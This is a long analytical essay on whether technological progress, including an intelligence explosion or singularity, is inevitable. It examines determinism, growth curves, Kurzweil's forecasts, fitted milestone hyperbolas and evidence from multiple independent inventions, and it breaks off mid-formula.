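# Whether technological progress has an inevitable direction

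## What it means to call a technological future inevitable

To call a technological outcome inevitable is to claim that it will occur whatever choices people could realistically make. Writers have made this claim about the full automation of work and about machines that match human intelligence. A much-debated case is the intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines improve their own design, each generation making the next more capable. The statistician I. J. Good described it in 1965, and writers still disagree over whether it will happen regardless of what people do, like the next solar eclipse, or is something people could choose to bring about or not, like a canal through an isthmus.

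A person can think an intelligence explosion very likely without thinking it inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) distinguishes two groups of writers who expect artificial intelligence to transform society. The "strong" group holds that the transformation must come. The paper's early example is the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued in 1983 that people could be more certain of the outcome than of the technical process leading to it, which he called "not important". The "weak" group holds only that the transformation is probable, given certain conditions. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named two such conditions, that present trends in technology continue and that superintelligence turns out to be feasible. He thought both were likely but neither was guaranteed.

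Predicting a future differs from calling it inevitable, because a prediction can rest on a guess about what people will choose. Someone who puts the chance of a new airport at 95 per cent may be quite sure that the government could still decide against it.

### Four claims that pass for one another

Discussions of inevitability tend to mix the following views.

- Determinism: every event has a cause, so that the state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes everything that happens afterwards.
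- Fatalism: an outcome will come about whatever anyone does, so that effort to change it is pointless.
- Technological determinism: technology develops by its own logic and largely shapes society, rather than the reverse.
- Convergence: different paths lead to the same end.

To call a technological future inevitable is to make a claim about what people could prevent, which determinism does not settle. Suppose that determinism is true, and that an engineer inspects a bridge on a Monday, finds a cracked girder and closes the road, so nobody dies. The state of the world in 1900 already settled that the drivers would live, but it did so through the inspection. If the engineer had stayed at home, a lorry would have gone through the deck on Tuesday. A fatalist about the drivers has to hold that they would have lived with or without the inspection, and determinism does not support that view. Similarly,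 if determinism is true, earlier events have already settled whether an intelligence explosion will occur, but they have done so through the decisions of engineers, investors and legislators.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* distinguishes determinism from fatalism by what guarantees that an event will happen. Under determinism, natural laws and earlier conditions produce the event. Under fatalism, the event is guaranteed by the will of the gods, divine foreknowledge or some purpose built into the universe. One can imagine a world in which either view is true and the other false. Modern claims of inevitability seldom appeal to gods, although Fisher and Severini note that the inventor Ray Kurzweil has called the technological singularity humanity's "destiny".

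Philosophers also use "fatalism" for the broader thesis that human choice has no influence on future events. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, calls this "barely coherent", and it is hard to defend as a thesis about everything, since choices are plainly among the causes of what happens. It makes sense when restricted to a single outcome, such as the date of the next eclipse, which nobody's choices affect. Fatalism about a particular technology could therefore be true, but someone has to show this for that technology rather than infer it from a general principle.

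One apparent way to show that the future is inevitable, which Aristotle discussed, uses logic alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* illustrates the argument with two people speaking in 1900. One says that a sea battle will take place on 1 January 2100, and the other says that it will not. It seems that one of them must be right. If the state of the world in 1900 makes her prediction true, then nobody born later can change whether the battle happens. The weak step is the assumption that a prediction is made true by the state of the world when someone makes it. A prediction can be true because of what happens on the day it describes, which may depend on what admirals decide the week before. Likewise, a prediction made now that machines will be redesigning themselves in 2060 may be true because of what engineers do in 2059.

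The sea-battle argument contains a useful definition of inevitability. In it, the battle is "necessary" as of a certain date if nothing can prevent it from then on. An event can therefore be preventable in one decade and inevitable in the next. A claim that some technology is inevitable is incomplete without the date from which it became so. Someone who thinks the outcome became unavoidable in 2020 disagrees with someone who thinks it was unavoidable from the first stone tools.

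Predictability is also distinct from inevitability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a deterministic system can be impossible to forecast, because in chaotic systems tiny initial differences grow into large ones, and that parts of a non-deterministic world could still be highly predictable. An accurate forecast of when a technology will arrive would therefore not prove that nobody could have stopped it.

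Technological determinism concerns only one part of the world, but it makes a stronger claim about that part than determinism does. Buzzoni (2020), in *Is Technology an Autonomous Process?*, uses a classification by the political scientist Bruce Bimber. On the "nomological" version, technologies tend to develop on their own, and neither human effort nor political change can significantly steer them. On the "normative" version, technology continues by itself because people have let efficiency and productivity replace debate about ends, a habit they can drop. Bimber's remaining version concerns the unintended consequences of technology, and he considers it neither technological nor deterministic.

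Only the nomological version supports a claim of inevitability, and hardly anyone holds it in its pure form. Buzzoni finds passages that come close in Thorstein Veblen, Leslie White and Jacques Ellul, among others, but all of them grant society some influence over technology. His best candidate for the pure view is Theodore Kaczynski, who still allowed for one free act, a revolution against technology. Buzzoni objects that individuals control particular devices, and that some people in strategic positions have an important influence on what comes next. This is a good reply to the claim that nobody can influence technology, but it leaves open whether that influence changes where technology ends up or only how it gets there.

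The definition also joins two ideas that don't depend on each other. Technology might shape society very strongly even though people freely chose which technology to build, or it might follow a logic of its own and have little effect on society. Still, the idea that technology drives history remains influential outside philosophy. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that influential people's belief in this idea has real consequences even if the belief is false.

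### Attractors and the single run of history

Convergence is the most promising of the four views for defending inevitability without appealing to gods or a mysterious force inside machines. It draws on the mathematical idea of an attractor, which is a state, or set of states, that a system approaches from many different starting points.

A ball released anywhere on the inner wall of a bowl rolls down, overshoots, rolls back, loses energy to friction and comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is the attractor, and the starting points from which the ball ends up there, in this case everywhere inside the rim, are the attractor's basin. A ball released outside the rim ends up somewhere else. Small random knocks along the way change the ball's path but not where it comes to rest, so the outcome can be certain even when the path depends on chance.

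In these terms, to call a technological future inevitable is to claim that every choice people could realistically make would keep society inside one basin. A believer and a critic can agree that an attractor exists but disagree about whether its basin is so wide that no feasible treaty, tax or taboo could move society out of it. The picture also omits that laws and institutions can reshape the basin itself, by altering the incentives that make one technological path easier than another.

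To test whether a system has an attractor, an end state it tends toward from many starting points, researchers would run it repeatedly from different ones. Human history has happened only once, and its course alone can't establish whether other starting points would have led to the same outcome. The evidence about technology is weaker still, because the supposed end state has not yet arrived and observers have to infer it from the current trend. Researchers can look for partial substitutes for repeated runs, such as societies that developed separately or inventors who worked without knowledge of each other, but how independent those cases were is itself open to dispute.

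### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Some arguments for a fixed technological future rest on a growth curve and come with a date attached. One equation covers most of the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^(1+b)

Here x is the size of whatever is growing, such as a population, an economy or a stock of knowledge; t is time; dx/dt is the speed at which x increases; k is a positive constant; and b measures how strongly size feeds back on growth. Dividing both sides by x gives the proportional growth rate, k·x^b.

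When b = 0, that rate is k whatever the size of x, so growth is exponential, with a constant doubling time of about 0.69/k. At 2 per cent a year, x doubles roughly every 35 years and is finite at every date.

With b above 0 the growth rate rises as x rises. In the case b = 1, as *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) puts it, the rate is directly proportional to the size of the growing thing. To see where this leads, let x0 be the size at a starting time t0 and solve the equation:

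x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − b·k·(t − t0)

As time passes, the right-hand side shrinks steadily towards zero. When it reaches zero, x^(−b) is zero as well, and that can only happen if x is infinite. Setting the right-hand side to zero gives the singular date, the date at which the formula reaches infinity:

singular date = t0 + 1/(b·k·x0^b)

In hyperbolic growth like this, the doubling time keeps shrinking, fast enough for the formula to reach infinity at a finite date. The philosopher Toby Ord classifies the whole family of curves by the exponent on x, as shown below in the notation used here.

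| Value of b | Growth | Doubling time | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | linear | lengthens | none |
| −1/2 | quadratic | lengthens | none |
| 0 | exponential | constant | none |
| above 0 | hyperbolic | shrinks | t0 + 1/(b·k·x0^b) |

When b = 1, the solution has the form N = C/(T − t), where N is the size, C is a constant and T is the singular date. N equals C/200 when 200 years remain and doubles to C/100 when 100 years remain. The next doubling takes 50 years and the one after that takes 25, because each uses up half of the time left. After ten doublings, N is 1,024 times its original size and about ten weeks remain. World population followed a hyperbolic pattern between the years 1 and 1958, according to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024). Taken literally, a curve of this form requires the population to double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy,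 once fewer than eighteen months remain.

The feedback needs an exponent only slightly above 1 to produce a singularity. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as (n+1)/n, set k and the starting size to 1, and found a singular date at t = n. An exponent of 2 gives a singularity at t = 1, an exponent of 1.01 gives one at t = 100, and an exponent of exactly 1 gives none. In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) similarly found across a range of models that even small increasing returns tend to produce radical growth. This may suggest that singularities are easy to come by, but it also makes them hard to establish from data. With an exponent of 1.01, each doubling takes only about 0.7 per cent less time than the one before. The existence of a singular date depends on that difference, which the errors in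 most historical data would hide.

Accelerating growth does not necessarily have a singular date, a finite time at which the curve reaches infinity. If successive doublings take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on, each half as long as the last, the total never exceeds 24 months, and the curve has a singular date. If they take 12 months, 6 months, 4 months, 3 months and so on (12 divided by 1, 2, 3, 4), the total grows without limit, and the curve has no singular date even though each doubling is faster than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes growth that is faster than exponential but has no vertical asymptote as an important and neglected class. The distinction matters for a common way of presenting Vinge's idea. Principia Cybernetica Web gives scientific discovery a doubling period of about 15 years, adds that this period is getting shorter, and calls the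 process "super-exponential, and possibly hyperbolic". The shortening period supports "super-exponential" but does not establish that growth is hyperbolic, which is what would give it a singular date.

Even when a curve is hyperbolic, the date at which it reaches infinity depends on the formula's assumption that growth is continuous, with every increase feeding back at once. Real growth happens in steps, since people take time to be born and machines take time to build. With b = 1, k = 1 and a starting size of 1, the continuous equation reaches infinity at t = 1. A version that adds x² once per unit of time goes 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and is finite at every step. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* also finds that the discrete version of its model does not diverge in finite time, and remarks that real-world systems behave the same way. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that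 singular growth in a self-improvement loop would require the time per round to fall rapidly towards zero.

People who fit such curves to data often say as much. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette estimate that both population and economic output reach a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, and they interpret it as a sign of an abrupt change to a new regime. They also note that the population growth rate peaked in 1970, about eighty years before that date, which they take to mean that the transition has begun.

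A singular date is therefore different from an attractor, although both can sound like a destination. An attractor is a state that the system reaches from many starting points, while a singular date is a time that shifts with the starting point. For example, when b = 1, halving x0 doubles the wait. *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture* calls such singularities "movable". It also discusses the logistic equation, in which a population grows towards the number that its environment can support. If that number stays fixed, it is an attractor whose basin includes every starting size above zero, because a population that starts below it rises to it and one that starts above falls back.

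Every positive starting size in the hyperbolic equation eventually leads to infinity, so a defender of inevitability might reply that the blow-up is a common fate. But no real quantity reaches infinity, and the equation doesn't describe what happens once it fails. The reply also assumes that society will keep following the equation whatever people choose to do, which is what a claim of inevitability has to establish.

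### What "singularity" refers to

A technological singularity is a supposed future point at which technological change becomes so fast or so profound that earlier models of the world stop working. Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), separated three schools of thought about it. The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is Kurzweil, holds that technological change feeds on itself and, in its strong form, that it follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Vinge's school holds that once minds smarter than human ones exist, people can no longer foresee what will happen, because that would take a mind at least as smart. The intelligence-explosion school, which goes back to Good, expects improvements in intelligence to set off further improvements. Yudkowsky argued that the modest forms of these ideas support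 one another but the strong forms conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099 means making predictions about a period that Vinge considers unpredictable, and assuming that smarter designers would not speed the trend up.

Whether "the singularity" is inevitable therefore depends on which of the three meanings is intended, and evidence for one may count against another. None of the three requires a singularity in the mathematical sense, a date at which a growth curve goes to infinity. Kurzweil's date, which LessWrong's *Singularity* gives as 2045, comes from growth that he takes to be exponential, and an exponential curve stays finite at every date.

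## The argument that history is accelerating towards a date

Kurzweil's date of 2045 rests on a general claim about how technology develops, which he calls the law of accelerating returns. His essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. In his view, both speed up because each stage supplies tools that shorten the next. DNA gave living things a digital record of what had worked, and engineers now use computers to design better computers.

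Money adds a second feedback, because people spend more on improving a technology as it becomes cheaper and more useful. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, gives the example of computing, which consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s and had annual revenues of more than a trillion dollars by the time he wrote. He concludes that the growth rate itself increases.

Exponential growth usually ends when some resource runs out. Rabbits multiply exponentially when they reach a new country, until they exhaust the food and space. Kurzweil accepts that every particular technology meets such a limit and follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. But he holds that when one technology nears its limit another takes over, so a chain of S-curves adds up to continuing exponential growth. His main example is computing, which has passed through electromechanical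 calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines by the number of calculations per second that $1,000 would buy, and found that this number doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time of the essay. He expected transistors on flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

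He also argues that evolution, unlike a rabbit population, draws on resources that are "relatively unbounded". One is the order that evolution has already built up, which grows as evolution continues. The other is variety in the surroundings, which comes from mutation in biology and, in technology, from human ingenuity and changing markets. He grants that matter and energy can support only so much computation, but does not expect technology to reach that limit this century.

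The essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys and W the stock of knowledge about building computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a speed proportional to V. Together these give

dW/dt = k·W

which is exponential growth, the case b = 0 in the equation of the previous section. He then lets total spending on computers grow exponentially too, so that k is no longer constant but rises with time. The result is a double exponential, a curve whose growth rate itself grows exponentially. It eventually overtakes any ordinary exponential, but it is still finite at every date.

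The model has no singular date because it assumes that computing power, V, is proportional to knowledge, W. If V rose more than proportionally with W, b would be above 0 and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil calls his assumption conservative because, he says, independent improvements multiply one another's effects. So a small change to the model, in a direction he thinks realistic, would give it a singular date.

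### What happens in 2029 and 2045

Since 1999, Kurzweil has predicted that a machine will pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge who converses with it by text cannot tell it from a person. In his 2005 book, he expected both the hardware and the software for human-level intelligence to exist by the end of the 2020s, with the software coming largely from study of the brain.

The year 2045 is his date for the Singularity itself. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a page by a research group that studies forecasts about artificial intelligence, reconstructs the calculation from the 2005 book:

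1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second. The world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing, so each year's new machines will roughly match all human brains.
3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, and each year's new machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

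Kurzweil does not count the early 2030s as the Singularity, because he thinks the expansion of intelligence by then will not be profound enough. AI Impacts objects that he gives no clear reason why machines that match all human brains would not be profoundly disruptive, but machines that exceed them a billion times would be. The group also points out that he never compares the speed of progress in software and hardware, so the software might not be ready when the hardware is. His date is therefore an extrapolation of computer prices plus a judgement about how much computing is enough. His book's charts of evolutionary history support the general idea of acceleration, but he does not use them to calculate the date.

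*The Singularity is Nearer*, Kurzweil's 2024 book, keeps both dates and describes "singularity" as a metaphor, but the predicted change is smaller. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting people to multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by 2045, whereas the 2024 book puts the increase in the millions. He also states the law more narrowly. In 2001 he applied it to all technology and to any true evolutionary process, while the 2024 introduction states it for information technologies, which become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next easier to design.

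The newer book also contains figures that fit the law less well than he suggests. In 2005 he wrote that the price-performance of information technology was doubling about every year, and that the doubling time was getting shorter. The 2024 book gives a doubling time of about sixteen months for computation, and reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as it did in 2005. Doubling every year for eighteen years would have given a factor of about 260,000. The reported growth is still extraordinary and exponential, but it shows no sign of the rising growth rate that the double exponential requires.

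Kurzweil has at times claimed inevitability outright. He describes his first book, published around 1990, as presenting a future "headed inevitably toward machines greatly exceeding human intelligence". Sarosiek (2025), in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia*, finds the same claim about human-level AI in the 2024 book, and objects that Kurzweil's confidence in the two dates reflects a belief that acceleration is necessary more than evidence. In the 2024 introduction, Kurzweil writes that humanity's survival is in question if people fail to meet the challenges that the new technologies pose. This condition concerns whether the transition goes well, and he still treats the advances themselves as on their way.

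### The "Countdown to Singularity" chart

The 2005 book supports the idea of a single accelerating process with a chart of major events. They run from the origin of life through the first complex cells, the Cambrian explosion (when most animal body plans appeared), mammals, primates, upright walking, *Homo sapiens*, agriculture, writing, printing and the industrial revolution to the computer and the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years before the present each event occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step along them multiplies the number of years by ten.

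On these axes the events lie close to a straight line. Kurzweil takes the line to show continual acceleration, with biological evolution leading directly into human technology. The gap between events shrinks from two billion years, between the first life and complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

He anticipated the complaint that he had picked events to suit the line. A second chart combines fifteen lists, including some from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points scatter more widely because the lists differ on dates and on which events matter, but they follow the same trend. A third chart plots 28 "canonical milestones", which the physicist Theodore Modis produced by grouping similar events from different lists.

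Modis's dates, which he counted back from the year 2000, show what the straight line amounts to:

| Milestone | Years before 2000 | Years to next milestone | Gap as a share of time before 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of life | 4 billion | 2 billion | 0.50 |
| First mammals, birds and dinosaurs | 210 million | 71 million | 0.34 |
| Chimpanzees and humans diverge | 5.1 million | 2.9 million | 0.57 |
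| Agriculture | 11,000 | 6,093 | 0.55 |
| Industrial revolution | 225 | 125 | 0.56 |
| DNA structure, transistor, nuclear energy | 50 | 45 | 0.90 |

The next milestone on the list typically arrives after about half the time between the last one and the year 2000 has passed. The median share is 0.51, with the lowest for mammals and the highest for DNA. Critics reply that a list compiled at any other date might show the same pattern.

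### Panov, Korotayev and the fitted hyperbola

Kurzweil did not calculate a date from his milestone chart, but others have done so from similar lists. The physicist Alexander Panov presented such a calculation in Moscow in 2003. He listed twenty "phase transitions", beginning with the origin of life four billion years ago and the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere 1.5 billion years ago. Later entries include the first stone tools, the Neolithic revolution, the rise of empires between 800 and 500 BC, the steam engine and telegraph, and the information revolution, which he dated to 1950. He added the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991, which gives the length of the last interval.

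Panov found that each phase was on average about 2.67 times shorter than the one before. Intervals that keep shrinking by a constant factor converge on a single date, which Panov put at 2004.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, took up Panov's idea of plotting the frequency of transitions rather than the gap between them. The frequency is one divided by the gap, so a gap of 100 years becomes a rate of 0.01 transitions a year. He then looked for the curve of the following form that best matched the data:

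y = C/(T − t)^β

Here y is the number of transitions per year, t is the calendar year, T is the singular date, and C and β are constants. He fitted the equation separately to Panov's list and to the version of Modis's list that Kurzweil used, which omits the Big Bang.

| | Modis's list | Panov's list |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 27 | 20 |
| C | 2.054 | 1.886 |
| β | 1.003 | 1.01 |
| Singular date T | 2029 | 2027 |
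| R² | 0.9989 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. Because β is so close to 1 in both cases, Korotayev drops it and writes the Modis result as y = 2.054/(2029 − t). With C rounded to 2, this gives one transition per century in 1829, 200 years before the singular date, and one per thousand years in AD 29, 2,000 years before it. It also implies that each gap between transitions is about half the time left before the singular date, as in the table of Modis's milestones. The equation is a case of hyperbolic growth with b = 1, so whenever the rate of transitions doubles, the rate's increase per year quadruples.

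Korotayev is impressed by the agreement because the two lists have little in common. Modis worked in Geneva from Western sources, and Panov worked in Moscow from mostly Russian ones. Korotayev finds no source that both men used, at least for the first version of Panov's list. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and date on both. He writes that he had serious doubts about such lists and still has many complaints about their choice of events and dates, but the match persuaded him that a real regularity lies behind them. He adds that the equation has the same form as one that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted in 1960 to world population, which had a singular date in late 2026.

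The R² of 0.999 is less decisive than it looks. The rates on Modis's list range over about eight powers of ten, so a curve with the right overall slope will account for nearly all the variation even if it misses individual gaps by a wide margin. The gap between the first stone tools and *Homo sapiens* is about 50 per cent longer than the equation predicts. The singular date is also hard to estimate precisely. Moving it by twenty years makes almost no difference to the predicted rate for anything older than a few centuries, so the estimate depends heavily on the last few entries. Panov's 2004 and Korotayev's 2027 come from the same list by different methods. Korotayev attributes much of the close agreement between the singular dates to coincidence.

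### Exponential or hyperbolic

Korotayev remarks that Kurzweil consistently calls the pattern exponential although his chart is hyperbolic. A few pages after the chart, Kurzweil's 2005 book prints the curve y = 1/x to explain mathematical singularities. Korotayev observes that the milestone data follow essentially the same curve, y = 2/x, and that Kurzweil did not notice this.

He is right about the chart. Kurzweil states that the rate of major technical change doubles every decade. If the gap between milestones was five years in 2000 and the rate had always doubled every ten years, the gap in 1800 would have been about five million years. The doubling time must have been far longer in the past, and Kurzweil does say that the acceleration is itself increasing. But a straight line on his axes requires the doubling time to shrink in proportion to the time left before a particular date, when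 the rate becomes infinite. The mistake doesn't affect his forecast for 2045, which comes from computer prices. But the chart and the forecast rest on different growth laws, so the chart can't be evidence for the exponential growth that the forecast assumes.

### What Korotayev expects at the singular date

Korotayev reads the singular date as the sign of an inflection point, after which he expects the pace of change to begin a long decline rather than explode.

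Korotayev's main reason is that world population stopped following its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before the singular date. He thinks the two curves describe one process. He reports calculations by Alexey Fomin suggesting that population grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8 between one human-era transition and the next, roughly the factor by which the intervals shortened. More people meant more potential inventors, and inventions allowed more people to live. If this feedback drove the acceleration, the acceleration should have weakened when population growth slowed, and Korotayev believes it did. He cites a range of studies, all from 2018 or earlier, that find slowing economic and technical growth in recent decades.

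Others who work with such lists have reached similar views. According to Korotayev, Modis places the peak rate of change around 2000 and expects the rate to fall afterwards, and Panov later studied the slowing of scientific and technological growth. But the historian Akop Nazaretyan takes the curve more literally and expects the intervals between transitions to shrink to zero around the middle of this century.

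### From a past pattern to a necessary future

People who disagree about this accept much the same record, so neither the record nor the equation fitted to it settles what comes next. Anyone who says that acceleration will continue has to explain what causes it and why the cause will last.

Kurzweil's law provides such an explanation by describing a mechanism, which requires a new technology to be available each time an existing one reaches its limit. In computing, he can point to four times when a new technology took over in this way. That is good evidence that successors are often found, but a small sample from which to conclude that they always will be.

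The mechanism is also limited by people, because if the pace keeps rising, human researchers will eventually be unable to think fast enough to sustain it. Kurzweil replies that machine intelligence will take over the work and continue the trend. But the arrival of machine intelligence is one of the things the trend is supposed to predict, so the argument is circular unless there are separate grounds for expecting such machines. Kurzweil's grounds are the price of computing and progress in understanding the brain.

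Kurzweil's law could make continued growth very likely without making it inevitable. His best support for inevitability is a remark in the 2001 essay that every point on his curves came out of an intense human drama of innovation and competition, yet the curves are smooth. If thousands of separate decisions, many of them mistaken, have left the trend intact, perhaps no decision affects it much. This is reasonable evidence that the trend does not depend on any one inventor or company. But the inventors and companies were competing to build better computers, and their results cannot show what would have happened if they, or their governments, had agreed to stop.

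## The argument that inventions come in a fixed order

Another argument for inevitability is that each invention makes others possible, in an order that nobody chose. This argument does not depend on a growth curve or a predicted date. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) compare humanity to a stream running into a valley. People can put up barriers, but these only delay the water. On this view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order and way, whatever anyone chooses now. These technologies include machines that can do virtually every human job.

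The three authors work at Mechanize, a company that sells simulated tasks on which AI systems learn to do people's work. They end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs there. They gain if readers believe them, which is a good reason to check their evidence but doesn't make their argument wrong.

Their case for a fixed order has four steps:

1. Each invention depends on earlier ones. Nobody could have built a telescope before learning to grind lenses.
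2. Inventions appear soon after they become possible, and several people often make the same one independently.
3. Societies with no contact arrive at the same basic technologies when they face similar problems.
4. So a problem often has only one efficient solution, and physical constraints and economic incentives, rather than choices, fix what people develop and in what order.

The argument that a fixed order of inventions leads to full automation also depends on the claim that nobody can hold back a technology that offers a large advantage.

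The writer Kevin Kelly had earlier made a similar case in *Progression of the Inevitable*. He cites trends such as Moore's law that hold steady despite attempts to shift them, technologies that appeared in the same order on different continents in ancient times, and the frequency of independent discovery. He grants that nobody can prove the point beyond dispute without a time machine.

### What prerequisites settle

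Hardly anyone denies that inventions have prerequisites. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, a reply to the Mechanize essay, agrees that nobody could have invented the internet before the Industrial Revolution. But prerequisites leave much of the order open. For example, ground lenses have to come before the telescope, and a source of electric current has to come before electric lighting. There are 24 possible orders for these four inventions, and six of them meet both requirements. In three of those six, electric lighting comes before the telescope.

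Longer chains allow more possible orders. Two separate chains of ten inventions, each in a fixed order, can interleave in 184,756 ways. Links between the chains rule out many of these, and real technologies have many links. Even so, a tree of prerequisites shows only which inventions can't come before others. Drago, for example, sees no reason in principle why tools for attack have to come before tools for defence in computer security.

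The claim that inventions appear soon after they become possible would, if true, narrow down the order in which they can come. If every invention arrived exactly ten years after its last prerequisite, for example, the tree of prerequisites would determine when each one appeared. The argument therefore depends on how promptly and reliably people make inventions once they become possible.

### Inventions made more than once

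In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. It includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the discovery of Neptune (Adams and Leverrier). In a passage quoted by Kelly (2010), they asked whether the electric railway was inevitable, given the railway and the electric motor.

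Later researchers extended the count of multiple discoveries, in which two or more people independently make the same discovery or invention. The sociologist Robert Merton used 264 cases in a 1961 paper, and Dean Simonton collected 1,434. Merton concluded that multiple discovery is the dominant pattern in science, and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. Barnett and colleagues quote this passage to support their view.

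The lists are uneven. Ogburn and Thomas put question marks beside many of their dates and named nine claimants for the telescope. Their entry on heredity lists Gregor Mendel in 1865 and three other botanists in 1900. So more than one person could find Mendel's laws, but biologists went without them for 35 years after his discovery.

One of the best cases for a fixed order is the process that now produces the world's aluminium. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France discovered it independently in 1886. Aluminium oxide melts only above 2,000 °C, which makes it very hard to split with an electric current. Both men dissolved it in molten cryolite, a fluoride mineral, so that the current could split it at about 1,000 °C.

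Hall and Héroult arrived at the same method because few other substances would have worked as well. Chemists had used electric currents to split water since 1800, but smelting had to wait for a large, cheap current, which batteries could not provide. Ogburn and Thomas date the self-exciting dynamo, a practical generator, to the 1860s. If Hall and Héroult had both died young, somebody else would probably have found the process before long. But both were working in industrial countries, with the same chemistry and a ready market for a cheap light metal. Their success shows what such countries were likely to find, but it is little evidence of what a society with no use for aluminium would have found.

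The telephone is a weaker case, although the coincidence is more striking. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a caveat, a notice that an inventor was working on something and meant to patent it. According to Barnett and colleagues, the patent office recorded Bell's papers as the fifth filing of the day and Gray's as the thirty-ninth, and the two designs were almost identical. But the writer Brian Potter, who has classified such cases, could not decide whether Gray's work was a serious attempt to build a telephone or only a description of one. Either way, someone else would probably have invented the telephone soon without Bell. But both men were Americans who knew the telegraph well, so the case doesn't show whether separate histories would lead to the same invention.

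*Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) attributes simultaneous discoveries to shared knowledge. In its account, Newton and Leibniz both arrived at calculus by working with the same late seventeenth-century concepts and tools. More generally, the paper attributes such breakthroughs to a common culture that draws many researchers to the same frontier. On this account, simultaneous discoveries are good evidence that particular individuals are replaceable but poor evidence that their culture is, because both discoverers belonged to it.

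Even independence between individuals can be hard to establish. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways of vulcanising rubber, but Hancock apparently began only after obtaining a sample of Goodyear's rubber. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) looks at a body of mathematics that turned up in fields from neuroscience to traffic flow. It counts between six and twelve convergent discoveries, depending on how strictly one defines independent derivation.

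### How common multiples are

A list of examples shows that multiples happen but not how often, because its compilers went looking for them. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that start from a whole population of papers or patents and count how many have a double. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, made a similar count for about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. The last two rows of the table come from Potter and the others from Clancy's review.

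| What researchers counted | Share with more than one inventor or discoverer |
|---|---|
| Research projects, from a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| New technical terms in evolutionary medicine, 2007–2011 | 5.6%, probably an overestimate |
| US patents in formal disputes over who invented first | about 0.02% |
| Major inventions, counting successes and near-successes | 38% (72 of 190) |
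| Major inventions, also counting failed attempts and workable descriptions | 55% (105 of 190) |

Clancy inferred the first figure from the survey, in which 1.2 per cent of respondents said somebody had already beaten them to their current project. He assumed that respondents were, on average, halfway through their projects.

These rates help estimate what would have happened without a given discoverer. If a researcher drops a project and there is a 2 or 3 per cent chance each year that somebody else publishes the result, the chance that nobody has done so after twenty years is between 54 and 67 per cent (0.97²⁰ and 0.98²⁰). If the yearly chance is 10 per cent, the figure falls to 12 per cent. Clancy thinks the higher rate may be more accurate for important ideas, because they attract more people. In structural biology, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as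 many submissions as the median group. He concludes that the broad course of science and technology is robust, but the particular directions in which it branches are not.

Clancy thinks the most fragile discoveries are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried because his sample includes such inventions, electrical induction among them, and the overall rate of multiples is still high. But he calls this weak evidence, because he did not calculate their rate separately. He also points out that minor inventions mostly go unrecorded, so it is hard to check whether they had several inventors too.

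The legal scholar Mark Lemley claims in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that surveys of hundreds of significant technologies show that two or more teams invented almost all of them at nearly the same time. Potter's count is far lower, even with failed attempts included. Lemley adds that the exceptions often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. Such inventions are poor candidates for inevitability, since another inventor would have needed similar luck.

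A large study from 2025 comes down on Merton's side. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that had displaced an earlier one. They used the disruption index:

D = (Ni − Nj) / (Ni + Nj + Nk)

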